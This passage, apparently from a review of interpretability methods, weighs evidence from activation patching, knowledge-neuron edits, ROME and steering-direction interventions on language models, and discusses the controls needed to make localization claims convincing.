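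Wu and colleagues also argue that the evidence from real models is weak. The patch in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a task, so three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. The criticism of Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts is harder to answer. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, and a direction fitted that closely may do nothing except produce that one answer.

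Although they disagree about the label, both groups expect such directions to be common in MLP blocks that lie between the components that perform the task. If they are right, patching will likely succeed at many blocks, including some that contribute little to the task, so success at any one block is weak evidence about its role.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. This can be harmless, for example if later layers ignore the unusual part. But in a small network built for the paper, adding the average difference in activations between two classes changed one example's class only by activating a neuron that no natural example of either class activates. In some contexts the same intervention produced a third class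 instead, and researchers would miss this unless they tested those contexts.

### Shifted probabilities and unchanged answers

Whether an edit counts as a success also depends on what researchers measure. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar in BERT. They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", and made most singular words more likely.

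Editing these neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form, even though the changes in probability seem to confirm that the neurons control grammatical number. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 1.7% to 47.9% for knowledge-neuron edits, depending on the model and dataset.

Redundancy may explain the unchanged answers, but they count against the claim that the knowledge is stored in those neurons alone. It is also unclear what the plural neuron represents. Suppressing it lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but often appears with plural nouns, so the neuron may represent which words occur together.

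ROME changes nearly every targeted answer, but often only for the exact wording used in the edit. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The edits can't establish that, because their narrow effect may come from how ROME changes the weights rather than from what the weights stored before.

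### Evidence that would count for more

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, ran several checks that make a success more convincing. They studied matrix determinants and integration by parts, using calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. In five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, they identified late layers that contribute most to the sign, then subtracted a "minus" direction there while the model ran.

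A successful edit is stronger evidence for a localization if matched controls fail. In faulty solutions where Llama-3.3-70B had written a minus, the intervention changed the sign in 35% of cases for determinants and 81% for integration. The control for the direction, a random direction of the same size, changed 1 sign in 923 across all models. To control for the site, Agarwal and colleagues removed the sign direction from five chosen layers together and compared the effect with that of removing it from each of 40 random sets of five layers. On new data, the chosen layers had a larger effect than all 40 sets for both tasks in Llama and for determinants in Qwen-2.5-72B. Given Wang and Veitch's result, such controls should also include the best edit available at each random site.

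In four of the five models, subtracting more of the direction changed more signs. This shows that the direction matters, but it doesn't test the localization score, because the site stays the same. To test the score, researchers would have to apply equally strong edits at sites with low, middling and high scores and check whether the effect grows with the score. Hase and colleagues did this for individual facts in GPT-J and found almost no relation.

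In Llama's correct determinant solutions, the same intervention spoiled 95% of the minus signs and none of the 72 plus signs. It therefore acts on minus signs in general, whether or not they are wrong. In Mistral-Small, it also changed many wrong minus signs, but it spoiled 79% of the correct plus signs for determinants and 93% for integration. A test on wrong minus signs alone would have counted the intervention as a success in both models.

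Agarwal and colleagues fixed their layers, direction and pass marks before scoring 2,253 new cases, and 23 of their 29 predictions held. New inputs can also reveal when an intervention relies on unnatural activations. In Grant and colleagues' synthetic tasks, an intervention's distance from natural activations explained 73% of the variation in its performance on a related task.

A failed edit is hard to interpret even with good controls. In Phi-4, the sign emerged as late as in the other models, but the intervention changed only about 4% of the wrong minus signs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since about 15 layers write the sign and the chosen sign typically leads by 17.8 logits on determinants. But when they replaced the output of the 15 most important layers with its average, the lead fell by only 1.34 logits. Either other components compensated, or the scores were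 high for the wrong layers.
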